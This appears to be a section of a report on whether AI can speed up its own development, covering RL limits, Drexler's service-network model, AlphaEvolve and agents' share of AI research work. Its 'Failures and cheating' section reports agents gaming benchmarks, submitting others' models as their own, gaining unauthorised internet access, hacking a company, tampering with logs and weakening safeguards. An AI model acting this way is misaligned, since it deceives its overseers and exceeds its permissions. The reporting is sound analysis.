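Researchers on the other side of the dispute have found ways around this. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites ProRL, earlier work in which training expanded what a model could do on puzzles it had initially handled badly. The researchers' own test used puzzles in an invented programming language that no model could have seen before. The starting model solved none of them in 128 attempts. The researchers first gave partial credit for each test a program passed, then rewarded only complete solutions. For about 450 steps the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Then its success rate rose sharply, and it eventually solved all of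 them. Stopping after 400 steps would have seemed to prove that the model could not learn the task.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) got past the limit with outside help. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the edge of a model's ability and trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 of them before starting reinforcement learning. Their method raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. A company with the world's best model has no stronger teacher, so it would have to get those solutions by having its own model reason for longer.

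Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training improves simple skills until the model can combine them into solutions it could not produce before. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time. It will solve the problem about once in 27,000 attempts. If training raises the rate to 95% per step, it will succeed more than a third of the time. The model could sometimes do each step before training, but users would reasonably say that it had gained an ability.

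Evidence from chess suggests that both effects occur. Shen, Li and colleagues (*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, 2026) trained models on human games and then on puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning strengthened good moves the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes brought out good moves the model had almost never chosen, but it also reinforced bad moves. Models with more pretraining also improved faster under reinforcement learning, and the researchers saw the same pattern in a small maths model. Short rounds of reinforcement learning may therefore still depend on slow pretraining runs.

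Yue and colleagues' result is strong evidence about standard training on small and medium-sized models, but Sun and colleagues' experiment shows that reinforcement learning can sometimes go beyond the starting model. Better odds of success also matter a lot for the pace of AI progress. An agent that succeeds on its first attempt instead of its hundredth does the same work with about a hundredth of the computation, and nobody has to sort through 99 failures.

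### Longer reasoning and what it costs

In October 2025, Ord gave a more pessimistic estimate. Using published charts from OpenAI and other companies, Ord separated two effects of reinforcement learning. The training improves the answers a model gives after a fixed amount of reasoning, and it lets the model make good use of much longer reasoning. Most of the gain came from the longer reasoning, which in one comparison was about 30 times as long.

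Ord also estimated how much more computation each approach needs. Raising a benchmark score from 20% to 80% typically took about 100 times as much reasoning per question, or about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. An advance as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would need roughly a million times as much reinforcement learning. Early increases added little to total training computation because reinforcement learning was a tiny part of it. By July 2025, a chart from the AI company xAI suggested that reinforcement learning used as much computation as pretraining for its Grok 4 model, so further increases would multiply the total. Ord concluded that progress from scaling up computation would be slower than many people expected, and that timelines were longer as a result.

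This is a problem for the loop in particular. Longer reasoning is amplification, while distillation should produce better answers at a fixed length. If most of the gain comes from reasoning for longer, each new model starts only a little above the last, and every answer still requires the long reasoning. The 14-billion-parameter model that went from 21% to 66% fits this pattern, since its answers became more than four times as long.

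Ord's estimate has weaknesses. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of one of the main charts, and the figures describe the training methods of 2024 and 2025. Better methods could get more out of the same computation, and models have continued to improve quickly since Ord wrote.

The cost of running models is also falling. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ord for 80,000 Hours, guessed that a given model gets a little less than ten times cheaper each year. At a full tenfold a year, a model that costs $10,000 an hour to run would cost $10 an hour three years later. If longer reasoning makes an answer 30 times as expensive, then after about 18 months that answer would cost what the short one did originally.

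If that guess is about right, the price of long reasoning would delay progress more than block it, although Ord replied that the savings will eventually reach a limit. Such a steep fall in price would weaken Ord's case for longer timelines, but it wouldn't show that repeated distillation can keep improving the best models' abilities.

### Why checkable answers matter

The loop needs a way to tell which amplified answers are better. In maths and programming, a computer can mark millions of attempts and discard the bad ones, so the next model is not trained on mistakes. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* contrasts this with training a chatbot to write text that people like, where the reward is subjective.

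Companies can train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer and use its scores as rewards. DeepSeek did this for general questions, with 66,000 pairs of answers that another of its models had compared. But the longer a model trains on such scores, the more likely it is to find answers that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek therefore didn't use a learned reward model for reasoning problems. In the final stage of R1's training, it used the preference scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. The company said that large-scale reinforcement learning remains an open problem for tasks such as writing, where there is no reliable way to score answers.

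R1 still improved a lot on tasks without checkable answers during that final stage. Its win rate on a test of user preferences rose from 62.1% to 87.6%, while its score on the 2024 AIME rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. A model can clearly improve without checkable answers, then, at least at making its answers more appealing to whoever judges them. It is harder to test whether the same method can make a model a much better strategist or scientist, because the judge would have to recognise work better than its own.

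Ord suggested a version of the loop for essays, in which a model writes many drafts, edits them several times and keeps those it rates as most original and least flawed. This would work only as well as the model's own judgment, and real feedback is often too slow or scarce to replace that judgment. Ord pointed out that a model cannot learn to write persuasive emails to a regulator by sending 10,000 of them and seeing which ones work.

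Skills learned on checkable problems might also carry over to other fields, but the evidence is mixed. When DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning mainly to reasoning problems, R1's score on a broad exam of academic knowledge rose from 74.1% to 83.8%, but its results on two tests of user preferences barely changed overall, with one up and one down. Sun and colleagues found that models could solve harder versions of problems they had trained on and combine skills learned separately, but did much worse when a problem needed a different kind of solution. Ord noted that skills also transferred poorly in earlier reinforcement learning, where DeepMind had to train a separate agent for each Atari game.

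A loop that worked only in maths and code could still bring superintelligence closer, because so much of AI development is programming. But even in these fields, the loop needs answers that can be checked quickly. DeepSeek did little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took too long to run, and R1 was not much better at it than the company's previous model. The choice of which idea to try in the next large training run is even harder to check, because a company may not learn whether it chose well until it has paid for the run.

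## Networks of specialised AI services that improve AI development

Repeated distillation is meant to make a single model better at many things, but AI development could also speed up through many narrower systems that each do part of the work. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler called this arrangement Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

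A service is a task that an AI system performs for a client, which can be a person or another program. According to Rohin Shah's summary of Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, a service delivers a limited result using limited resources in a limited time. Drexler's main example is translation. A superhuman translator might need to know a great deal about history, philosophy and engineering, but each job would still end with a translated text.

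Developing a new service is also a task, so some services can build others. If a client asks for something that no existing system can do, the network builds a system that can. Drexler argued that the network as a whole could then do everything people expect of a general AI, even though no single system in it could. Such a network could eventually be superintelligent.

### How an improvement moves through the network

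Drexler argues that advances in AI will gradually automate and speed up all human tasks, including the parts of AI research that people still do. This recursive improvement doesn't require any system to rewrite itself. The argument assumes from the start that AI will become capable of all human tasks. Drexler wrote that it requires no assumption about how fast or in what order this will happen, so it describes a route to superintelligence without giving a date.

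When Drexler wrote, researchers were already using programs to search for better network designs, training settings and rules for updating a network's weights. People still had to decide what the programs should search through, and Drexler expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time. But automating the narrower work could help people test their ideas much faster.

The report lists services for design, implementation, optimisation, criticism and testing. Suppose the network is looking for a training method that needs less computation. A design service proposes several candidates, an implementation service writes the code, and an optimisation service makes it run quickly on the available chips. Testing services then train small models with each candidate and compare the results with those of the current method, while a rival service looks for cases where the new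 method fails. The best candidate goes into a shared library.

Developers can now use the method to train a better translator. They can also use it to train new versions of the services that designed, wrote and tested it, which will then do the next round of research better or with fewer resources. Training these new versions makes the improvement recursive. Each service stays fixed while it works, and other systems build and test its replacement.

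### Is the network safer, and is it as fast?

Drexler claimed that this arrangement would be safer than a self-improving agent and that it need not be slower. These claims rest on different arguments, and one could be right even if the other is wrong.

The safety claim relies on the boundaries between services. Developers can test each service separately, restrict the information it receives, have independent systems criticise its work, and monitor which other services it uses. Drexler gives the example of a system that organises food production. Its use of food preparation and delivery services would raise no concern, but a request to a service that can synthesise neurotoxins might trigger a warning. Drexler also argues that optimising a system hard for a limited task would leave it no spare computation for plans of its own.

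Drexler did not think these measures would remove the danger. The same services could help people build dangerous agents or commit crimes, and a network of harmless parts could behave in ways nobody expected.

The claim about speed has two parts. First, Drexler expected a self-improving agent to be harder to build than an automated research network, because it would need all the network's abilities and developers would also have to fit them into a single autonomous system. Second, human oversight need not slow research down. New algorithms and training methods have no direct effect on the world, so basic research could run with little human involvement. People would concentrate on applications, where finding out what clients want is part of the job anyway.

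Drexler's model keeps progress fast by removing people from basic research, which sets the overall pace. Shah points out that an intelligence explosion could still happen this way. If the model is right, it gives no reason to expect more time before superintelligence. Drexler also expected familiar harms such as criminal misuse and economic disruption to arrive sooner than most people thought.

The report treats nearly complete automation of AI research as the natural end of a trend that had already begun. Some readers took it to be describing a slower process. *Book Review* (2019), on the blog Slate Star Codex, said that automating every part of AI research might be possible in theory but "wouldn't be anybody's first choice", which is hard to reconcile with the report.

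### Would a single general system do better?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, summed up the main objection in *Comments on CAIS*: more powerful individual services are harder to make safe, but less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Ngo still thought services would probably replace people at most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system.

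Ngo doubted that separate services could handle tasks that do not split easily. Writing the critique, for example, meant keeping an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revising it often and drawing on a lot of background knowledge, and Ngo could not see how to divide that understanding between services. Yudkowsky raised a similar objection to Christiano's scheme, but Ngo thought the problem was probably less serious for that scheme because it allows layers of splitting that people cannot follow. Drexler's services must each do a known job, since otherwise, Ngo wrote, one could call each lobe of the human brain a service.

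Shah raised a related objection based on the history of deep learning. In computer vision and language processing, developers had got better results by training one system on a whole task than by joining separately designed parts. Shah expected networks of services to come first, because they need less computation, and unified systems to replace them gradually as computing power, data and model size grew.

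In an email reply that Shah published in part, Drexler attributed the apparent advantage of a unified agent to "an illusion of simplicity". Combining every function in one agent hides the work of AI development without reducing it. A complete network would also include services that coordinate the others and give clients a single point of contact.

This is a good answer to the view that a general agent is a simpler idea, but a weaker one to Shah's point, which was about training. Developers do not need to understand how to organise all the functions inside a large model if training can produce an arrangement that works.

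A commenter under Shah's summary suggested a compromise in which a translator, a keyboard corrector and other services all use the same language model and send their errors back to improve it. Shah broadly agreed that this was possible, but thought the shared model would be harder for people to interpret. Sharing the model would improve the network's performance but weaken the boundaries that make it safer.

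Another objection is that one very powerful learning algorithm could make the modules unnecessary. Shah accepted that if someone found such an algorithm, a general agent might arrive before comprehensive services. The report argues that being able to learn anything is different from having learned it. Because time, data and computing power are limited, even a perfect learner would not be competent at everything. One commenter added that developers could put the same algorithm into every service without turning any of them into an agent.

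That would keep the jobs separate, but one system might still do several of them. Ngo noted that people use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need the same faculties, it is probably more efficient to build those faculties once, in a system that can learn new tasks without retraining.

### The cost of coordination

Dividing up a job also creates work. Each service has to receive the right information, return something the next one can use and often wait for others to finish. Errors also build up. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a 50-step job succeeds only about 61% of the time unless something catches the mistakes. Checks reduce the errors but take more time and computation.

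Some second-hand evidence suggests that these costs can outweigh the benefits. Personal Learnings, a collection of reading notes, describes an article citing a December 2025 study by Google and MIT. The study found that adding agents can make performance worse, because coordination work grows faster than the system's capability. According to the same article, teams running dozens or hundreds of agents had settled on fairly simple agents, careful central direction and only two levels of hierarchy.

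In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Drexler answers that coordinating tools is itself a task, so AI can take it over too. Coordination could then take much less effort, but Ngo had already pointed out that a service that assigns work to all the others would need a broad understanding of the world and would have to follow complex plans for a long time. If that service pursued a goal of its own, it could use all the others to achieve that goal.

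People also cause delays. Ngo imagined a chief executive who could no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice or on the way another AI carried it out. The company would have no reason to keep the executive, and might end up with one combined system told to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. Competition could therefore turn a network that starts with human oversight into something much like the agent it was supposed to replace.

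How quickly this could happen affects how much time people have to prepare. Drexler hoped that superintelligent services would exist before superintelligent agents, so that people could use the services to build defences. Wei Dai, another commenter under Shah's summary, asked why there would be a gap, since someone could connect a planning service to one that carries out plans, give both internet access, and have an agent almost as soon as the parts existed.

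Shah thought such an assembly would be easier to control than an agent trained as a whole, since people could read the plan before anything acted on it. But someone in a hurry could skip that step. Drexler also accepts that services would make agents easier to build, and that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. So the time to prepare might be short even if services come first.

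### AlphaEvolve, a measured case

The clearest measurements of a specialised system improving AI development come from Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). AlphaEvolve is a coding agent that searches for better algorithms using two of Google's general-purpose Gemini models, a fast one to produce many ideas and a stronger one to produce better ideas. The models write programs, which automatic evaluators run and score. A database stores the results, and an evolutionary algorithm chooses which programs to show the models in the next round.

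AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini, has helped make Gemini's own training faster. One of its targets was a kernel, a small piece of code that runs a heavily used calculation on a chip. This kernel multiplies large matrices during training. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split the multiplication into smaller pieces, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

The overall gain is much smaller because the kernel accounts for only a small part of training. If a component takes up a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times faster, the fraction of total time saved is

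f × (1 − 1/s)

With s = 1.23, the part in brackets is about 0.19, so a total saving of 1% means the kernel took up about 5% of training time. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only that 5%, a limit known as Amdahl's law.

A 1% saving on a 100-day training run is one day. Halving the run would take 69 such improvements, each removing 1% of the remaining time. The effect on AI progress is smaller still, because the main training run is only part of the work of developing a model. Drexler writes that relaxing one bottleneck "yields only incremental change", while breaking all of them would be a revolution.

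AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. By May 2025, Google had used the rule for more than a year, recovering an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources. The gain is small as a percentage, but it applies to a very large number of computers and requires no new chips.

The expert time saved may matter more for research than either of these figures. Optimising a kernel used to take specialists weeks, and AlphaEvolve reduced that to days of automated experiments. This frees the specialists for other work and lets researchers try designs that would not have been worth weeks of tuning. Google DeepMind did not measure how much this sped up its research as a whole.

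### Chip design and the 2026 results

AlphaEvolve also proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Engineers had already heavily optimised the circuit. The new version passed tests of its correctness, and Google included it in the design of an upcoming chip.

Google DeepMind's update *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the AlphaEvolve system had become a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, described this as "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". The system also took two days to find better rules for deciding what a computer keeps in its fast temporary memory, while a similar effort by people had taken months.

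| Where AlphaEvolve was used | Gain on the component or task | Reported effect on the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication in Gemini | 23% faster | 1% less training time |
| Job scheduling in data centres | Not given | 0.7% of Google's computing resources recovered |
| A standard attention kernel | Up to 32.5% faster | Not given |
| Rules for temporary memory | Two days instead of months | Not given |
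| A large model at the payments company Klarna | Not given | Training speed doubled |

Klarna's result is far larger than Gemini's. Google's engineers had probably removed most of the easy inefficiencies from Gemini's training, while an ordinary company's model may have had plenty left. If so, tools like AlphaEvolve could help the rest of the industry more than they help the leading laboratories, at least at first. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's total training time, so it does not show whether the effect on Google's models has grown.

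The generation time, meaning the time for one trip round the feedback loop, is also much longer for hardware than for software. Google can use a faster kernel in its next training run, but it has to manufacture and install a new chip before it can use an improved circuit. Once the chip is installed, however, the improvement applies to everything that runs on it.

Google announced a private preview of AlphaEvolve for Google Cloud customers in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) and made it generally available in July 2026. Like the training loops that work best in maths and code, it still works only on problems where a computer can score the answer.

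### How well the model fits present practice

AlphaEvolve fits Drexler's description in some ways. It does a defined job, people choose the goal, and independent evaluators check every result. But it runs on general models that can also write essays and answer medical questions. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a largely sympathetic reassessment written more than four years after Drexler's report, says he left out these foundation models. Companies train such large models once on very broad data and then adapt them to many tasks, whereas Drexler generally pictured something closer to training a separate model from scratch for each job.

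People disagree about how much this matters. One commenter on that reassessment argued that the field could have produced an economy of modular services but instead produced three big laboratories with three big models. The author replied that OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model at the time, was still a bounded service and did not coordinate with its copies to pursue long-term goals. That reply is weaker now that companies sell agents that carry out long tasks, although people still set most of those tasks.

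*Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* argues more strongly against specialisation. It argues that frontier models are the best systems for every task that AI does well, with a few exceptions such as Go. Specialised products that beat them tend to lose their lead within months, because the next general model absorbs whatever made them better. Commenters replied that a general model still needs instructions, documents and tools for each job, so every copy becomes specialised while it works.

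Others still expect specialisation to help. Goldfeder (2026) argues that an AI can be extremely useful without being general, and that human intelligence is itself specialised. The startup Noeri, which Clark quotes in the newsletter *Import AI*, says its research showed that a small model directing a team of other models and tools can outperform frontier models. If that holds for AI research, a company could get better results by organising its existing models well, without waiting for a larger one.

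Drexler's recent writing puts less weight on narrow components and more on how people organise them. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* describes AI research speeding up as thousands of tools make thousands of tasks easier. One of its examples is automatic differentiation, software that works out how to adjust a neural network's weights. Researchers once did this mathematics by hand for each new type of model, and automating it helped make deep learning widely accessible. Language models now act as general interfaces to such tools, and can also propose solutions and review results.

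In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler claims that events have moved in this direction and that systems of many components now dominate. He compares a good arrangement to a large human project, with competing models proposing plans, people choosing between them with AI advice, and specialised systems carrying out limited tasks under supervision. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, presented Drexler's approach as a shift from thinking about single systems to thinking about institutions.

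As Drexler argued, progress in AI development comes from many tools and models working together, and companies normally build and test a new model separately from the one in use. But broad training has produced better components than narrow training for most of the jobs that matter in AI research, as Ngo and Shah argued.

This combination weakens the safety claim. Drexler expected each service to reliably lack skills far from its task, so a translation service could not drive a car. A general model brings nearly all its knowledge to every job, so developers have to rely on instructions, permissions and monitoring to limit what it does with that knowledge. Checks between services are also less independent if every service runs on the same model, because the copies may miss the same problems. Macmillan-Scott, Gavenčiak and colleagues want developers to restore some of the boundaries by limiting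 what each agent can do and how many resources it can use.

The claim about speed holds up better, and general models may strengthen it. In a network of separately trained services, an improvement to the translator does not help the code writer until someone adapts the improvement and retrains the code writer. When services share a model, one upgrade can improve design, coding and testing together. Each of these may be a small part of the research process, but a 23% gain across many parts would save far more time than the same gain on a single kernel.

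## What AI agents can now do in AI research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how an idea for improving a frontier model reaches the company's main training run. Researchers design the improvement, write evaluations to measure it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs during training and add the successful ideas to the main run. A failure at any of these steps can hold up the rest.

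Agents now do much of the work between choosing the question and deciding what goes into the main run, though people still do most of the work in those two steps.

### From a question to a training run

People set the research priorities at OpenAI. In the first eight months of 2026, high-level planning remained a very small fraction of the text that the company's coding agents produced. The amount of text is a crude measure of how much planning the agents do, because a decision to drop an approach can fit in one sentence, while testing an approach can take thousands of lines of code.

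Agents do more of the design work once someone has set the goal. In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which people chose an open problem in AI safety and wrote the scoring rubric, and Claude agents designed every experiment. Agents have also begun to contribute ideas for the largest models. In interviews for OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026), researchers attributed a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra to people. But they said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

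Writing code is the step that agents have taken over most completely. Claude now writes most of the code that Anthropic merges, up from a share in the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's staff don't all agree about the quality, but many think Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. Some research staff at leading companies delegate all their coding, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

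Some kinds of programming are still hard for agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between August and mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help on an estimated 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models. Their estimated success rate at watching training runs for problems was 79%.

Agents can often fix the problems they find. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the incident and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible. It reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that it would normally take two to three days. At OpenAI, several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments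 had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team has stopped holding them.

Agents are also good at rerunning other people's experiments. In CORE-Bench, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly 100% fifteen months later. But these tasks have a known answer. Interpreting a new result requires judgement about whether to believe it and what to try next, and OpenAI's researchers still criticise agents' judgement and complain about "AI slop".

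The last step is to merge a successful change into the main run. OpenAI's staff decide which results to pursue and whether to scale a system up, pause it or deploy it, but agents can do most of the preparation. In an example from Anthropic, Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

### What the company figures count

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish figures on how much research work agents do, but the figures measure different things.

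| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: tasks of two to four human hours | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) | Delegated tasks that agents finished with no human intervention |
| OpenAI: tasks of four to eight human hours | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) | The same |
| Anthropic: merged code | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) | Code that Claude wrote |
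| Anthropic: the most open-ended coding tasks | 26% (six months earlier) | 76% (May 2026) | Sessions that clearly succeeded without corrections, as judged by Claude |
| Anthropic: AI research and development | 1% (March 2026) | 26% (August 2026) | Work in which Claude does most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises |

OpenAI's figures cover only the tasks that researchers chose to give agents. The company cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so it is unclear how much of the rise in the success rate comes from better models. The rate would go up even with unchanged agents if researchers stopped giving them hopeless tasks, and it would understate the agents' improvement if researchers started giving them harder ones.

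An agent that needs help can still be useful. From January to July, people stepped in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. The unaided success rate leaves out these tasks, even though a researcher who spends ten minutes correcting an agent may save most of a day.

In September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition doesn't specify a success rate, so an agent can meet it and still fail, or need help, on most tasks that take a person half a day.

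The share of code that Claude writes is a looser measure than how often it succeeds unaided, because code counts as Claude's no matter how many corrections an engineer asked for. Agents can therefore write most of a company's code while often failing at particular programming tasks when left alone.

The 26% figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It covers all of the company's AI research and development, so it depends less on what people choose to delegate. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic compiled about 15,000 model development tasks from internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the AI's part in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.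 The index weights each task by the human working time involved.

By August, AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, and none of the work was fully autonomous. The jump from 1% to 26% in five months means that people went from working alongside the agent to supervising it in about a quarter of the work. It doesn't mean that Claude became 26 times as useful, because a measure with a threshold can rise suddenly when many tasks are just below it. The ratings come from Anthropic's own model. If they are too generous, the true level is lower, though the direction of the trend could still be right.

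### How long a task agents can finish

METR tests every agent on a common set of tasks, so changes in what people delegate don't affect its time horizon measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the task length, measured by how long an expert takes, at which an agent is predicted to succeed with a stated probability, usually 50%.

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs each agent six times per task and fits a logistic curve to the results. In its usual form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

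p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, since p is one half when t equals h, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for 80% reliability is shorter, and would be a quarter of h if β were 1.

Time horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks about as long as its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

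The professionals whose times serve as the human baseline are also new to each project, like freelance contractors. An employee who already knows the code could often finish sooner, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't cover everything an experienced researcher does in a day.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times, depending on where the trend starts. The growth rates in the table follow from them.

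| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | About 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | About 17 times |

These differences explain why news reports give the doubling time as either seven months or four. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. METR's earlier set of tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days for models since 2023, and the larger set gave 131, mostly because it lowered the estimated horizons of old models and raised those of new ones. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much the results depend on uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human times were consistently too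 long or too short.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. Claude Mythos Preview reached this limit in spring 2026, with an estimate of "at least 16 hours" and a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR had also measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest.

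METR added much longer tasks in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models including GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. This doubling time is within the range METR estimated for recent models in January, so the trend has continued past the point where the old tasks stopped being informative.

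### Tests against people

RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, compares experts and agents on seven open-ended machine learning engineering problems. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the agents. The agents of the time tried many things quickly but made poor use of extra time. METR has since included RE-Bench tasks in its time horizon measurements.

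Agents have improved greatly at this kind of work. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. The test is a small version of a research loop, in which the agent proposes a change, runs it, times it and tries again.

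PostTrainBench (2026) sets a broader task, in which an agent working alone has ten hours and one AI chip to turn a pretrained language model into a useful assistant. The best agent in the original paper averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions made by the models' own developers, who had far more time and computing power. In one narrower test of whether a small model could call software functions correctly, an agent's version scored 89% and the developer's scored 67%. These agents are now several generations old, so the averages are a poor guide to what current ones can do.

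The AI Scientist, a system described in *Nature* in March 2026, attempts the whole research process, from generating ideas to running experiments and writing papers. The team submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a leading machine learning conference. One passed peer review, which Chan and colleagues call an early proof of concept, and the team then withdrew it as planned. Workshops publish preliminary work and accept a larger share of submissions than the main conference does. The result therefore shows that a system could carry a modest project from start to finish, but provides little evidence about whether it could find something that other researchers would build on.

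Everyday work at a research organisation is harder to measure with a benchmark. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test of six models on tasks from the group's own work. The models included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on Epoch AI's general capability index, but none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

### Failures and cheating

Chan and colleagues point out that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Yet the same kind of agent can find the cause of a cluster-wide crash in two hours. This unevenness makes it hard to predict which jobs are safe to delegate to an agent, so someone usually has to check its work.

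Automatic tests catch only some of the problems in AI agents' code. In SWE-bench, a model has to fix real bugs in open-source software, and the project's own tests check the fix. Leading models now score close to 100%. But according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), human maintainers rejected half of the changes that passed, because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions. METR also found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Changes that a project can't merge still take up someone's time, even though the benchmark counts them as successes.

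Agents also cheat. METR has to check its runs for cases where an agent exploited the scoring without doing the task, and people review the suspicious ones. In June 2026, METR could not produce a reliable time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a case Metavert discusses under the heading of cheating. In PostTrainBench, some agents trained on the test questions, and others downloaded a finished model and submitted it as their own work.

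A more serious case came in July 2026. About 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents set up a makeshift message board, got unauthorised internet access and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. The agents also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release while it strengthened its research systems. In October, the company reported that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

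Honest mistakes in AI output also create checking work. On 6 October, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model, including formal versions of many of the proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. The Rundown AI suggests that faster AI research could create a similar burden, as agents propose more improvements than people can review.

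Agents can do some code review. Anthropic has Claude review proposed changes to its code before they are merged. In a retrospective test, the company found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Human engineers had missed all of those bugs.

### Choosing what to work on

METR's November update also tested judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored these and considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. In another task, models did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

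This is probably partly because reinforcement learning works best on answers a computer can check, and a computer can't check whether a research direction is a good choice.

Anthropic has evidence that a narrower kind of judgement is improving. Its researchers looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which a person worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. They picked 129 moments when the person had taken a detour that proved unhelpful. They showed various models only the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the person had made the better suggestion.

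Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the human choice could have been better, so these figures don't show that either model had better judgement than the researchers overall. The improvement from one model to the other is more informative, since both faced the same situations.

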